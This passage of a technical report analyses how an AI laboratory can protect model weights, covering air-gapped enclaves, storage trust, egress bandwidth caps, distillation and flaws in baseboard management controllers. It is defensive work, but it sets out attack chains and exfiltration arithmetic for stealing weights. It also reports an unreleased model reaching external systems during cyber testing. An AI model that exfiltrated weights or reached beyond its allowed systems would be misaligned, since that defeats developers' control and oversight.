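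If the laboratory adopted this design, the researcher's laptop would have no connection to the login servers, and the researcher would instead use a wired terminal in a shielded room. The attacker's best remaining route would probably be to hide something in code or data that the laboratory later brings inside. Thiergart and colleagues require a physically separate staging area for outside data, where software screens the data and people review what it flags. They concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

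### The argument for isolation

The case for an enclave rests on two premises. An attacker will sometimes control an employee's device, and any software that device can reach may contain a flaw unknown to its makers. An access check is itself software, so a capable attacker may get past it. If the weights are valuable enough to attract such an attacker, the laboratory should remove the connection.

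The premise about flaws has good support. RAND found that OpenSSL, a leading implementation of the encryption used across the internet, had 21 reported high-severity vulnerabilities in the nine years after its developers began grading their severity. RAND also judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

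Slower research is the most obvious drawback. A researcher who now changes one line and resubmits a job within a minute would have to wait for testing and signing. The SL5 draft reduces this delay by letting researchers and AI models run code without full human review on confined machines in the outer network. This helps with experiments on small models, but not with fine-tuning the main model or examining its internals, because both need the weights. RAND reports that experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

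Remote staff would have to come to an approved office. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in the protected areas, so a home office would be unlikely to qualify. A remote desktop on a home laptop would also need a connection the design forbids.

Isolation also does little about insiders, who are already behind the boundary. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, and press reports cited by RAND describe help from a mole and entry through hacked suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues propose background checks, monitoring and a two-person rule for sensitive operations. But they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against this kind of attacker, and suggest that governments may have to help.

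Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with the design. If one training step takes ten seconds, servers in a single building combine their results 8,640 times a day. If the weight updates are too large for the capped link, the laboratory has to move them between enclaves on encrypted physical media, and a daily courier allows only one exchange a day. The draft says that such training may be infeasible and offers one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning that synchronizes once a day. It leaves open whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough to relax the rule. The invented laboratory has only 1,024 servers and can keep them in one building, so the restriction has little effect until the laboratory outgrows the site.

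### The argument for checking every request

Supporters of zero trust argue that attackers eventually get past any boundary, and that a network which trusts its own machines then gives them easy access to the rest. If servers check every request instead, an intruder on a compromised machine can do only what its user and device are allowed to do. Staff can also work from anywhere, and the laboratory doesn't need a second set of terminals. Aurora and Stuxnet both support the first claim, and Stuxnet is stronger evidence because the boundary there was much stricter.

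Zero trust's requirement to check every request is harder to meet in a GPU cluster. A proxy can check a request to open a document, but no policy engine could approve every memory read between servers in a training job. The laboratory could check the user, the code and the servers when the job starts, but would then depend on a boundary around the job.

The access proxy is also exposed to the internet by design, so anyone can probe it, and one flaw might open every application behind it. But one proxy is easier to patch and watch than a hundred separately exposed applications. This is a good defense against criminals who use known flaws, but a weaker one against a state that finds a flaw first and keeps it secret.

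A second check at the checkpoint store would help only if it didn't fail along with the first. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to hold if all the others fail. The proxy and the store don't count as two layers if they both rely on the same policy engine.

Zero trust limits an insider, or an attacker acting through the researcher's laptop, to the researcher's own permissions. This is an improvement over a flat network, but it helps little if those permissions include reading the main model, because the attacker's request then looks legitimate. Checks on the laptop's condition may detect the malicious program, but the laboratory can't rely on them. It is therefore important to keep the number of people with such permissions small. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network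 and at most 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted to limit total access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

For the laptop attack, the choice depends mainly on who the attacker is. Zero trust with narrow permissions is a reasonable defense against criminals, and it burdens researchers less. The argument for isolation is stronger when the attacker is a state, though it relies more on expert judgment and the history of software flaws than on tests comparing the two designs.

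### Zero trust for the office, an enclave for the weights

A hybrid uses each model where its drawbacks are smallest. The laboratory would run email, chat and office applications under zero trust, and put the compute, storage, management and out-of-band zones in an enclave. It would have to remove the SSH conduit from laptops to the login servers, because SSH gives its user a command line inside the enclave. A narrower crossing could accept code for review and return results. This hybrid is less strict than the SL5 draft, which also puts research systems behind the air gap.

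The hybrid works only if an attacker who controls the office systems can't use them to control the enclave. The enclave needs its own user directory because the boundary is easy to cross if one account administers both sides. The enclave's cooling equipment needs similar care, since its networks may also connect to the office. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power and cooling as an open question.

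Code is a harder problem, because researchers would still write it on office laptops. An attacker who controls a researcher's laptop could add a few lines to a training program, and the laboratory itself would carry them into the enclave. Requiring a second person's approval helps, but an attacker who also controls the reviewer's laptop can approve the change. At SL4, RAND asks for a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving changes to the code that gives access to the weights, so that an attacker can't do both while the staff are asleep. The laboratory could also require reviewers to read and sign code on machines inside the enclave, which office malware can't reach, but the reviewers would still have to recognize the malicious lines.

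Research secrets remain exposed. Training methods take up far less space than weights, and many more people need to know them. If the code stays on office systems, an attacker there can steal it without entering the enclave. The laboratory can accept that risk or move the research into the enclave too, which brings back most of the drawbacks of the SL5 design.

Every copy of the weights also has to be in the enclave, which is difficult for a company that sells access to its models. For SL5, RAND proposes a tamper-resistant device that would run a model without ever releasing its weights, but in 2024 it knew of none that existed. Without one, the laboratory could keep a model in the enclave throughout training and internal testing, but to offer the model to customers, the laboratory would have to put a copy on servers that answer requests from the internet.

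## The compute and storage zone where model weights sit

The laboratory's diagram puts the GPU servers and the checkpoint store in separate zones, but the boundary between them is hard to defend. Training jobs need fast access to the same files the storage zone is meant to protect, and the storage usually relies on the GPU servers to check permissions.

Suppose one checkpoint is 2 terabytes. A parallel file system spreads files over many storage servers, and Guo and colleagues give speeds of up to terabytes per second. At one terabyte per second, the laboratory would save its checkpoint in two seconds. Through a firewall that handles 100 gigabits per second, the same save would take 160 seconds. A job that stopped to save every half hour would spend about 9% of its time waiting, with 8,192 GPUs idle.

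The laboratory could shorten the wait by having each server copy its part of the checkpoint to a local drive and send it on while training continues. But after a crash, every server has to read its part back before the job can resume. In practice, the laboratory can restrict which machines connect to storage and on which ports, because switches do that at full speed, but it can't inspect all the traffic. According to Guo and colleagues, a site also generally can't separate administrative privileges on storage from those on the computers that use it.

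### Trust in storage clients

A storage client is any machine that mounts the file system, meaning it attaches the file system so that the files appear alongside its own. When a researcher's job opens a file, the client's operating system typically sends the storage servers a request containing the researcher's numeric user ID. Either the client or the servers check that ID against the file's permissions, but in many configurations the servers have no independent proof of which user made the request.

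An ordinary user can't change their user ID, but root can. Many sites set their storage to refuse requests from root, but this gives limited protection because root on the client can switch to any other user's ID and send the request again.

Guo and colleagues therefore warn that a rogue machine able to mount the file system has complete control of the data on it. The machine can also forge traffic on the high-speed network and may gain privileges in other zones. It could be a GPU server that an attacker has taken over, or a computer an intruder has plugged into the storage network. They advise mounting a file system only inside its own security boundary, unless its protocol properly authenticates users.

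The same delegation of authority explains their warning that root on one compute server may amount to root across the system. Suppose an attacker with root on one GPU server adds a line to the startup script in an administrator's home directory, which every server mounts. When the administrator next logs in to a different server, the line runs there with the administrator's privileges. The attack fails if administrators keep their home directories off the shared storage.

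The attacker on the researcher's laptop can run code on a GPU server by submitting a job, but only as an ordinary user, who may not have permission to read the main model. If they then exploit a flaw in the server's operating system to gain root access, file permissions no longer protect any checkpoint the server can mount.

The laboratory has several ways to reduce this dependence on clients. Some file systems support Kerberos, a system that issues each user a cryptographic ticket for the storage servers to check. An attacker with root on a server could still steal the tickets of people whose jobs were running there, but couldn't forge tickets for anyone else. The storage servers can also offer different directories to different groups of machines. If servers that run small experiments can't mount the main model's directory, gaining root on one of them doesn't give an attacker access to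 it.

That division lasts only as long as the servers stay in their groups. When the laboratory moves a server from the main run to experiments, pieces of the model may remain in its memory or on its GPUs. Guo and colleagues highly recommend cleaning servers between jobs, for example by resetting the GPUs and rebooting, though they note that this must be balanced against keeping the machines busy. The laboratory can also give each job its own InfiniBand partition, which stops servers on different jobs from exchanging traffic. This should have little effect on speed because the network hardware does the checking, but the laboratory should measure the effect on its own jobs.

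Encrypting a whole file system protects the data on a stolen disk, but every client can still read the files. With separate keys for users or groups, an administrator without the key can't read a checkpoint. The servers training the main model need its key, however, so an attacker with root on one of them can read the weights while the job is using them.

### The path of a checkpoint

A checkpoint starts in GPU memory. Each server copies its part into its own main memory and then sends it to fast storage, sometimes by way of a local drive. The transfer to fast storage crosses from the compute zone into the storage zone. Home directories can easily defeat the separation between zones. If a researcher copies a checkpoint to their home directory to examine it, and the laboratory keeps that directory on a file server that office computers also mount, the weights become accessible from the corporate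 zone without any laptop connecting to the checkpoint store. Separate home directories for the cluster would prevent this. A size limit on them would also stop anyone from accidentally copying a 2-terabyte file there, though a small model could still fit within the limit.

Fast storage is expensive and fills up, so some sites delete files after a certain age. The laboratory moves the checkpoints it wants to keep to an archive, where, according to Guo and colleagues, data can stay for decades. Old checkpoints are easy to forget, but one saved near the end of training may be almost as valuable as the finished model, so the archive needs the same target level as the fast storage.

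A data-transfer node, a server for moving large files into and out of a cluster, often does the copying. It commonly has two network cards, one connected to the storage network and one to outside networks. Guo and colleagues note that such nodes may also share files over protocols that office computers use. Sites often don't put the node behind an ordinary firewall, which can slow large transfers, but in a "Science DMZ", a part of the network built for fast transfers.

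A node with one network card on the storage network and another on a different network connects the two. If packet forwarding is left on, the node acts as a router, and machines outside the storage network can send traffic directly to the storage servers. Turning forwarding off closes that route, but the node is still a storage client, so an attacker who logs in to it and becomes root can read whatever it mounts.

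The laboratory should therefore use two nodes. The first brings in datasets and mounts only the directory where they arrive. The second encrypts checkpoints and sends them to the archive, which is the only system outside the storage zone that it can connect to. Two nodes cost more than one, but researchers then have accounts only on the first node, which has no access to weights.

The laboratory copies the model from the archive to an evaluation cluster, where staff test it, or to a serving cluster, which answers users' requests. Either move puts the file in a zone with different staff and software. If the evaluation team uses cloud storage, it might put the weights and the test results in one bucket, the cloud's term for a container of files. If someone then lets analysts read the whole bucket so they can see the results, the analysts can also download the model. Putting the results in a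 separate bucket avoids this, and cloud storage policies can block some of the remaining mistakes.

A serving cluster may also belong to another company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where the company offers its Claude models. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic has promised to resist corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at those three companies. The objection is reasonable with respect to the zone's border, because the laboratory can control who requests a copy of the weights, but the provider's administrators may control the machines that hold it.

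### Capping what leaves

An egress cap limits how fast data can leave a zone. Even after an attacker has reached a checkpoint, a low cap slows the transfer and gives staff more time to notice and stop it. A 2-terabyte checkpoint (16 trillion bits) takes 160 seconds to transfer at 100 Gbit/s, 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s and 18.5 days at 10 Mbit/s. Without a cap, the two 100-gigabit links that NVIDIA recommends between a cluster and the outside could together carry it out in 80 seconds.

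A hardware cap on bandwidth, like the one Thiergart and colleagues want around Weight Enclaves, is safer than a limit set in a firewall's software. An attacker who controls the firewall can raise the software limit, but can't make a port run faster than its circuits allow. If nobody detects the theft, the hardware cap still holds, but it only delays the attacker.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the border, and say that a laboratory needs other controls if they are not. To keep the outputs small, they suggest putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, combining results before sending them, or removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

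For internal research, the assumption is plausible. A 10 Mbit/s link carries about 1.25 million characters of plain text per second, far more than the laboratory's staff could read. But a public service that sent 200 characters per second to each of a million people from one enclave would need a 1.6 Gbit/s link. An attacker who could use all of that capacity could copy the whole checkpoint in less than three hours.

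The attacker can also send less than the whole checkpoint. The table shows how long different thefts would take.

| What the attacker sends | Size | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checkpoint | 2 TB | 160 seconds | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Only its weights, at 16 bits each | 286 GB | 23 seconds | 38 minutes | 2.6 days |
| The same weights, rounded to 4 bits | 71 GB | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
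| Small model with 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 1 second | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 10,000 transcripts of 100 KB each | 1 GB | Under 1 second | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |

The figures for the weights alone assume a common training setup that saves 14 bytes for each weight. Only two of those bytes are needed to run the model. The other twelve help training resume, so an attacker who only wants to run the model can discard them. The attacker could also round each weight to 4 bits, which usually makes the model somewhat worse, but may be acceptable to them. Together, these two steps cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to 16 hours, so an attacker who started on a Friday evening could finish before staff returned to work.

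The laboratory should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the checkpoint on disk. For theft of the 71-gigabyte copy to take a year, the cap would have to be about 18 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. Few research groups could work through such a link, so any practical cap is a weak defense for small models.

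The cap also has to apply to the zone's total outbound traffic. If the laboratory limited each GPU server to 10 Mbit/s, 1,024 servers sending at once could still move the whole checkpoint out in 26 minutes. The laboratory therefore has to enforce the cap at the zone's border and count every exit toward it, including backups, log collection, the out-of-band network and the researcher's own SSH session. Thiergart and colleagues also call for tracking bandwidth use and monitoring for steganography (hiding data inside ordinary-looking traffic). Transfers on physical media bypass the cap, so they need separate approval.

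An attacker may not need the weights, because a developer can train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one involving roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement on tests in areas such as coding and cyber-offense. At 100 kilobytes each, or around 16,000 words, 10,000 transcripts would cross a 10 Mbit/s link in 13 minutes.

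A model trained on another model's outputs would probably be weaker than the original, but a bandwidth cap does almost nothing to prevent this kind of copying. Reducing the information in each output may work better. Anthropic replaces much of its models' visible reasoning with shorter summaries, and tested this by training other models on the resulting transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the transcripts helped those models clearly less in coding and cyber tests, with mixed results in biology. This defense suits a public service, but researchers inside the laboratory may need the full reasoning, so the laboratory would have to limit and record how much each of them takes out.

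### What laboratories have deployed

Anthropic has described its egress limits in the most detail. In May 2025, as part of stronger protections for the release of Claude Opus 4, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can detect unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic. In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic called this control more experimental than the others. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before detection became very difficult, which implies that they weren't that low yet. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

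By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that the limits made stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also segmented its network and rejected sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials were valid. The location check would stop an attacker who copied a researcher's credentials to their own computer, but not necessarily one working through the researcher's laptop on an approved network. Anthropic said its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new attack methods.

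Anthropic's August report still listed the egress limits among its ten controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have important exceptions. Anthropic's descriptions from 2025 and February 2026 don't give a rate either, so outsiders can't repeat the arithmetic above for its models.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was introducing a broader set of restrictions for its more capable models: isolated testing environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the immediate reason was that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning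 run while it strengthened its safeguards. Controls on outgoing traffic therefore have to stop unauthorized connections by the model itself as well as by thieves.

Anthropic has moved closer to cutting the connection altogether. It wrote in 2025 that egress limits were a step toward air-gapped networks, which might eventually be necessary. Its plan for a small trial, archived in *Previous goals*, included isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

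## Out-of-band management networks

Isolating the GPU servers from the internet covers only one set of their network connections. Each server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), with its own user accounts and usually its own network port. The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts before the server does. Administrators use it to remotely repair servers that won't boot.

### Why the BMC outranks the operating system

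*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk from the security firm runZero, lists what one login to a BMC provides, including the server's keyboard and screen, power switch, text console, firmware updates and virtual media. Virtual media is a disk image that the BMC presents to the server as if someone had plugged in a USB drive.

An attacker with that login could restart a GPU server from their own disk image. The laboratory's operating system would never start, so its file permissions, firewall and monitoring software would have no effect. Because the storage servers already accept that machine, the attacker might then mount the checkpoint store as root. Some BMCs can also read the server's memory while it runs. In 2019 researchers used an HPE BMC this way to recover the NotPetya malware's keys from a server it had locked. NSA (2023) adds that an attacker could disable Secure Boot, which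 stops a server from starting unapproved software.

Removing the attacker is difficult. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drives doesn't clean the BMC, because its software is on a separate chip. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked firmware upgrades to stay in place.

IPMI, the older of the two main protocols that administrators' software uses to communicate with BMCs, has a flaw in its login procedure. The BMC sends anyone who names a valid account a value calculated from that account's password, before they have logged in. An attacker can then test password guesses against this value on their own computer without being locked out. Security researcher Dan Farmer published this in 2013. A government alert from that July, CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, advised owners to restrict IPMI to specific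 management addresses.

The IPMI specification requires this reply, so manufacturers can't remove it without violating the standard. Some HPE models left the factory with eight-digit passwords, and one GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service still using their factory passwords.

Redfish, the newer protocol, works over HTTPS like an ordinary web service. It avoids IPMI's login flaw but has others. Moore's team found a flaw in one vendor's Redfish and web software that let an attacker gain root access to the controller without logging in.

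### Consoles, power units and GPU boards

The out-of-band network also reaches equipment other than servers. A switch has a console port where an administrator can type commands, and a serial console server makes many of these ports available over the network. An attacker who reached a switch's console would still have to log in, unless an administrator had left a session open, but could then rewrite the VLANs and access lists that separate the laboratory's zones. Rack power units turn outlets on and off remotely, so an attacker who reached one could interrupt training but not read a checkpoint.

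GPU boards have management controllers too, which report temperatures and accept firmware updates. The server's BMC communicates with them, and with network cards and power supplies, over an internal bus. According to Moore, the protocol on this bus accepts any component attached to it, and BMC software can mishandle the replies. A counterfeit or tampered board could therefore attack the BMC, but this attack would be hard to carry out from a researcher's laptop.

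### Separate cables and shared switches

Restarting a server through its BMC counts as out-of-band management even if the traffic shares a cable with everything else.

NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes a dedicated network with its own switches and cables as the most secure arrangement. NSA accepts VLANs on shared switches as a cheaper, less secure alternative. With VLANs, a mistake can send management traffic onto the ordinary network, where other machines may capture it, so NSA recommends strong encryption. It also warns that a login server shared by both networks is a bridge between them, so the laboratory's BMC accounts shouldn't come from the office user directory.

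The network diagram may also be wrong about where a BMC connects. Many boards let the BMC share the server's ordinary port, where it falls under access rules written for the server. Moore reports that a single IPMI command can move a BMC from its dedicated port to the shared one. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco reserve the command for administrators, while Huawei also lets less privileged operator accounts use it. An attacker who can issue that command can connect the BMC to the production network without moving a cable.

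### From a training job into the management network

The laboratory's table of conduits doesn't allow a GPU server to connect to a BMC. But the table covers only network traffic, and a server can communicate with the BMC on its own board without using the network.

*PMFault* (2023) documents this on a Supermicro server. Anyone connecting to the BMC over Ethernet had to log in, but software on the server itself could send IPMI commands without authenticating, through an internal interface called KCS. It could also create a BMC account and use it to log in over the network. Moore found the same weakness in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that NVIDIA, Dell and Supermicro build on. Unless someone turns on a filter, OpenBMC runs every command that arrives over KCS with full administrator rights.

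Two generations of baseboard management controller (BMC) chips from ASPEED, a major supplier, shipped with hardware bridges that let anyone with root access on the server read and write all of the BMC's memory. Researchers disclosed this in January 2019, and affected chips stayed on sale for years.

In the laboratory, an attacker who gained root access to a GPU server through the researcher's job could create an administrator account on its BMC. By exploiting one more flaw, they could run their own program on the BMC, whose port connects to the out-of-band network. If the other BMCs had the same password, the program could log in to them and start their servers from the attacker's disk image. One of those servers may run Base Command Manager, which controls all the other servers.

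runZero announced a demonstration of much the same sequence for 2026, starting from a compromised server and ending on other production servers. Shared passwords are a realistic assumption. Techzine quotes researchers at Lava as saying that stolen BMC credentials often work on several controllers in the same environment. A dedicated physical network doesn't block this route, because the attacker comes out inside it.

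### Closing the path

The laboratory can turn off the host interface, or limit it to the few commands a server needs, such as reading a temperature. It should do this in the BMC's settings. Moore also suggests blocking the relevant drivers in the server's operating system, but an attacker with root can usually load them again. Companies that rent out whole physical servers, where each customer has root, already disable KCS. Disabling it removes an easy way for administrators to reset a forgotten BMC password from the server. The bridges in the older ASPEED chips need a separate firmware setting.

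BMCs also rarely need to communicate with one another. If all 1,024 share a VLAN, an attacker can try any of the 523,776 connections between them. Moore recommends giving each device its own VLAN where the network allows it. This laboratory could do that, but Ethernet has only 4,094 usable VLAN numbers, so a larger cluster would need private VLANs. In a private VLAN, the switch passes traffic from each BMC only to the management servers.

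Base Command Manager still has to connect to every BMC. A compromised BMC could steal the password that Base Command Manager sends, or attack Base Command Manager with malformed replies. If each BMC has a different password, a stolen one won't work on the others. Malformed replies are harder to guard against, and the laboratory would have to rely on prompt patching and on monitoring the management servers for connections they don't normally make.

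### Flaws in the controllers

The most serious recent flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* dates its disclosure to March 11, 2025, and gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale. The flaw was in the Redfish host interface, which is meant for requests from the BMC's own server. An attacker elsewhere on the network could skip the login by forging one line of a web request.

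CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, and NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of July 16 for fixing it. According to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, which found the flaw, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Attackers had used BMCs before, however, and Moore's history includes the JungleSec ransomware of 2018 as well as iLOBleed. A catalog entry shows that someone has exploited a flaw, but not how often.

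Supermicro, a large maker of GPU servers, has struggled to fix the check that should stop a BMC from installing altered firmware. It issued a patch in January 2025, but *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that the security firm Binarly had found a way around it, as well as a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The Hacker News (2025) lists these two flaws at 6.6 and 6.4, both medium severity. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) presented a third round of findings in January 2026. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* attributes the latest flaw to an incomplete fix for one of the previous two.

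The flaws probably have medium scores because an attacker must already administer the BMC, or trick someone who does. Root access on the server meets that condition if the host interface is open. A laboratory that runs researchers' code on such servers should therefore treat these flaws as more serious than medium.

*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's offensive security team found in data center BMC firmware, along with nine working exploits. The team presented this work in 2023.

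Moore's 2026 project covered far more products. The team used AI models to help analyze firmware from 40 vendors and also tested physical servers. It confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical and 14 high in severity. Most require a valid login to exploit, but the team found four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that give administrator access without one. The platforms it assessed included NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the predecessor of the card that segments Ethernet traffic in the Rubin design. Chaining flaws generally led to administrator or root access on the controller. Altering the firmware was harder, and reaching the server behind the controller was harder still.

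Console servers and power equipment had similar problems. Lantronix, a console server maker, accounted for 11 of the confirmed flaws, and Eaton, a power equipment maker, for nine. One Eaton product line uses the same private key on every unit, so an attacker who extracts it from one can impersonate the others. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* also lists power devices from Raritan among the affected products. It postponed the technical details until coordinated disclosure with the manufacturers was complete.

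### Controllers on the internet and inside companies

Moore's scan found 83,659 BMCs on the public internet, along with 6,345 serial console servers and 875 power units. Another table in the same talk gives 82,455, a difference of about 1%. A 2013 census that Moore cites found about 100,000 exposed BMCs. The methods differ, but the number has not fallen much in thirteen years.

A careful laboratory wouldn't put its BMCs on the internet, so Moore's figures from 130,448 devices inside company networks are more relevant to it. The table compares these devices with those exposed to the internet. Moore's internet total includes 27,796 suspected decoys, which defenders set up to attract attackers. The middle column gives approximate rates without them.

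| Share of devices | Internet, all | Internet, without decoys | Company networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs no password, by flaws known before 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| The same, including Moore's new findings | 22.9% | 29% | 29.2% |
| The BMC gives out a value for guessing passwords | 18.6% | 24% | 47.4% |

With the decoys removed and the new findings included, the two groups are about equally exposed. The older weaknesses are still much more common inside companies. Moore attributes part of the gap to survivor bias, since the weakest controllers on the internet don't last long. Owners may also leave internal controllers unpatched because they rely on the firewall. The companies aren't a random sample, so the rates may not apply to AI laboratories. Even so, the rates make it risky to assume that an attacker inside the management network would find little to exploit.

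### What NSA and CISA recommend

The two agencies published joint guidance on BMCs in June 2023. In its announcement, CISA (2023) noted that organizations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network segmentation. The guidance also calls for monitoring the BMC's integrity and putting BMCs on a separate virtual network. NSA had called a dedicated physical network the most secure option in 2020. A virtual network is a reasonable minimum for an ordinary company, but the laboratory gave its out-of-band zone the highest target level, so it should follow the 2020 advice.

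CISA also issued a directive to federal civilian agencies that month. Its implementation guidance, *BOD 23-02*, gave them 14 days to take an exposed management interface off the internet or protect it with zero trust controls. CISA wanted those controls on a separate device so that a flaw in the interface wouldn't defeat them. The AMI flaw later illustrated this risk by bypassing the BMC's own login. The directive covered BMCs, as well as serial ports networked through a console server, but its list of device classes didn't mention rack power units. Security Affairs reported that researchers found Lantronix console servers exposed at federal agencies despite the directive.

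The directive does little about an attacker who is already inside the network. One of CISA's acceptable examples is an interface that anyone on the enterprise network can reach, so a laboratory could comply even if every office laptop could open the login page of every BMC. CISA's stricter examples use a separate management network behind either a zero trust enforcement point or a jump server, a protected machine that administrators must go through. Either would stop the laptop from connecting directly, but not the attack from a GPU server on its own BMC.

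### When isolation locks out the administrators

Strict isolation can also slow down the people who need to repair the network. On October 4, 2021, Facebook lost the connections between all of its data centers. During routine maintenance, engineers had issued a command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that joins the data centers (Facebook, 2021). A bug in an auditing tool let the command through, and the command shut down the backbone. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, then became unreachable, and this broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate.

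The out-of-band network was down as well, so Facebook had to send people to the data centers. Physical security slowed their entry, and once inside they had to work on hardware designed to be difficult to modify. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* puts the outage at about six hours. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* repeats press reports that engineers could not get into the buildings, whereas Facebook described only a delay. One contributor to a network operators' mailing list, in NANOG's *Disaster Recovery Process* (2021), thought the stories about locked-out employees had become exaggerated as people repeated them.

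Facebook argued that greater security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, called the company negligent because no single act should have such large consequences. His objection is more to the effect of one command than to the strict access rules, which Facebook could have kept while adding a second safeguard against a mistaken command.

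Facebook's outage is weaker evidence against isolation than it first seems, because an independent out-of-band network should have kept working when the backbone failed. Facebook didn't explain why its own did not. Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, had a similar failure. The Internet Society reports that Rogers' out-of-band network somehow depended on the production network, so engineers had to travel to the equipment. Separate switches, cables and address records would make a management network more secure and more useful in an emergency.

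Security and emergency repair place conflicting demands on remote access. If the office network and its user directory fail at night, administrators at home can't reach a management network that has no outside connection, and they can't log in to one that checks passwords against the office directory. A cellular modem with its own accounts would solve both problems, but it would also give attackers a way in that bypasses the firewalls on the laboratory's other connections.

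The laboratory could keep such an entrance unplugged. In an emergency, an administrator would phone the site, and a technician would call back on a known number before connecting the line, so an attacker would have to deceive a person as well as steal a password. The line should end at a firewall and a jump server, both of which Cisco's *Out of band best practices* includes in an out-of-band network. The jump server would need its own emergency accounts, with their passwords kept in a safe and an alarm whenever someone uses an account.

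Other preparations do little to weaken security. NSA recommends at least two management hosts, so that one failure doesn't remove all access. For critical devices, it also recommends serial connections or console switches, which stop a compromised device from opening network connections to others. On the NANOG list, Jeff Shultz advised keeping physical keys to controlled rooms where people can reach them if the access system fails, and making sure that door controls work without the internet.

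Out-of-band access needs testing. Facebook regularly practiced losing a data center or a whole region, but had never simulated the loss of its backbone. A laboratory could disconnect its office network and user directory during planned maintenance, then check whether an administrator can still restart a GPU server.

With a single building, the laboratory might do without remote access to its management network. If that added six hours to an outage, the laboratory would lose 49,152 GPU-hours, which is expensive but less serious than the theft of a model, which can't be undone. This works only if someone qualified is always near the racks, because a coolant leak could ruin hardware long before an administrator arrived from home.

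## Orchestration control planes and consoles exposed to the internet

Researchers have to send jobs to the orchestration control plane, so at least one of its interfaces must accept instructions from people who aren't administrators. The laboratory therefore can't keep the whole control plane on a network that researchers don't use, as it can with its BMCs.

Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, accepts jobs as web requests. Each request includes a command, which Ray runs on the cluster. In most software, letting a remote user run any command, known as remote code execution, is among the most serious security flaws, but a service that accepts jobs is designed to allow it. The same kind of request can start a training run or copy a checkpoint.

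If an exposed control plane or console has no login, an attacker who can connect to it can run code on the cluster without finding a flaw or stealing a password. What the code can read depends on the account it runs under.

### Six tools and their defaults

Besides Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray, AI developers often use Kubeflow, a collection of machine learning tools that runs on Kubernetes. Jupyter lets researchers write and run code in a web page called a notebook, and MLflow records experiments and the models they produce. The table shows the usual defaults, though companies that package or host these tools often change them.

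| Interface | What a user can do | Login by default | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API server | Start, change or delete containers, within the account's permissions | Yes, except for a few status pages | Management |
| Slurm controller | Run jobs under their own account | Yes, using a key that the cluster's machines share | Management |
| Ray dashboard and job interface | Run any command on the Ray cluster | Only on single-machine clusters, since October 2026 | Compute |
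| Kubeflow dashboard | Start notebooks and training jobs | Yes, but the sample installation has a published password | Management |
| Jupyter server | Run code and open a terminal on its machine | Yes, a random token | Compute |
| MLflow tracking server | Read and change experiment records and saved models | No, though the operator can add one | A small zone of its own |

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. An account that can create pods can usually run any program. If it can also create privileged pods, which have nearly the same access to a server as root, it effectively controls the server.

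Slurm uses a shared key to confirm the numeric ID of the user who submits a job, so an attacker with root on any machine that holds the key can submit jobs as any user. Storage that trusts its clients to identify users has a similar weakness.

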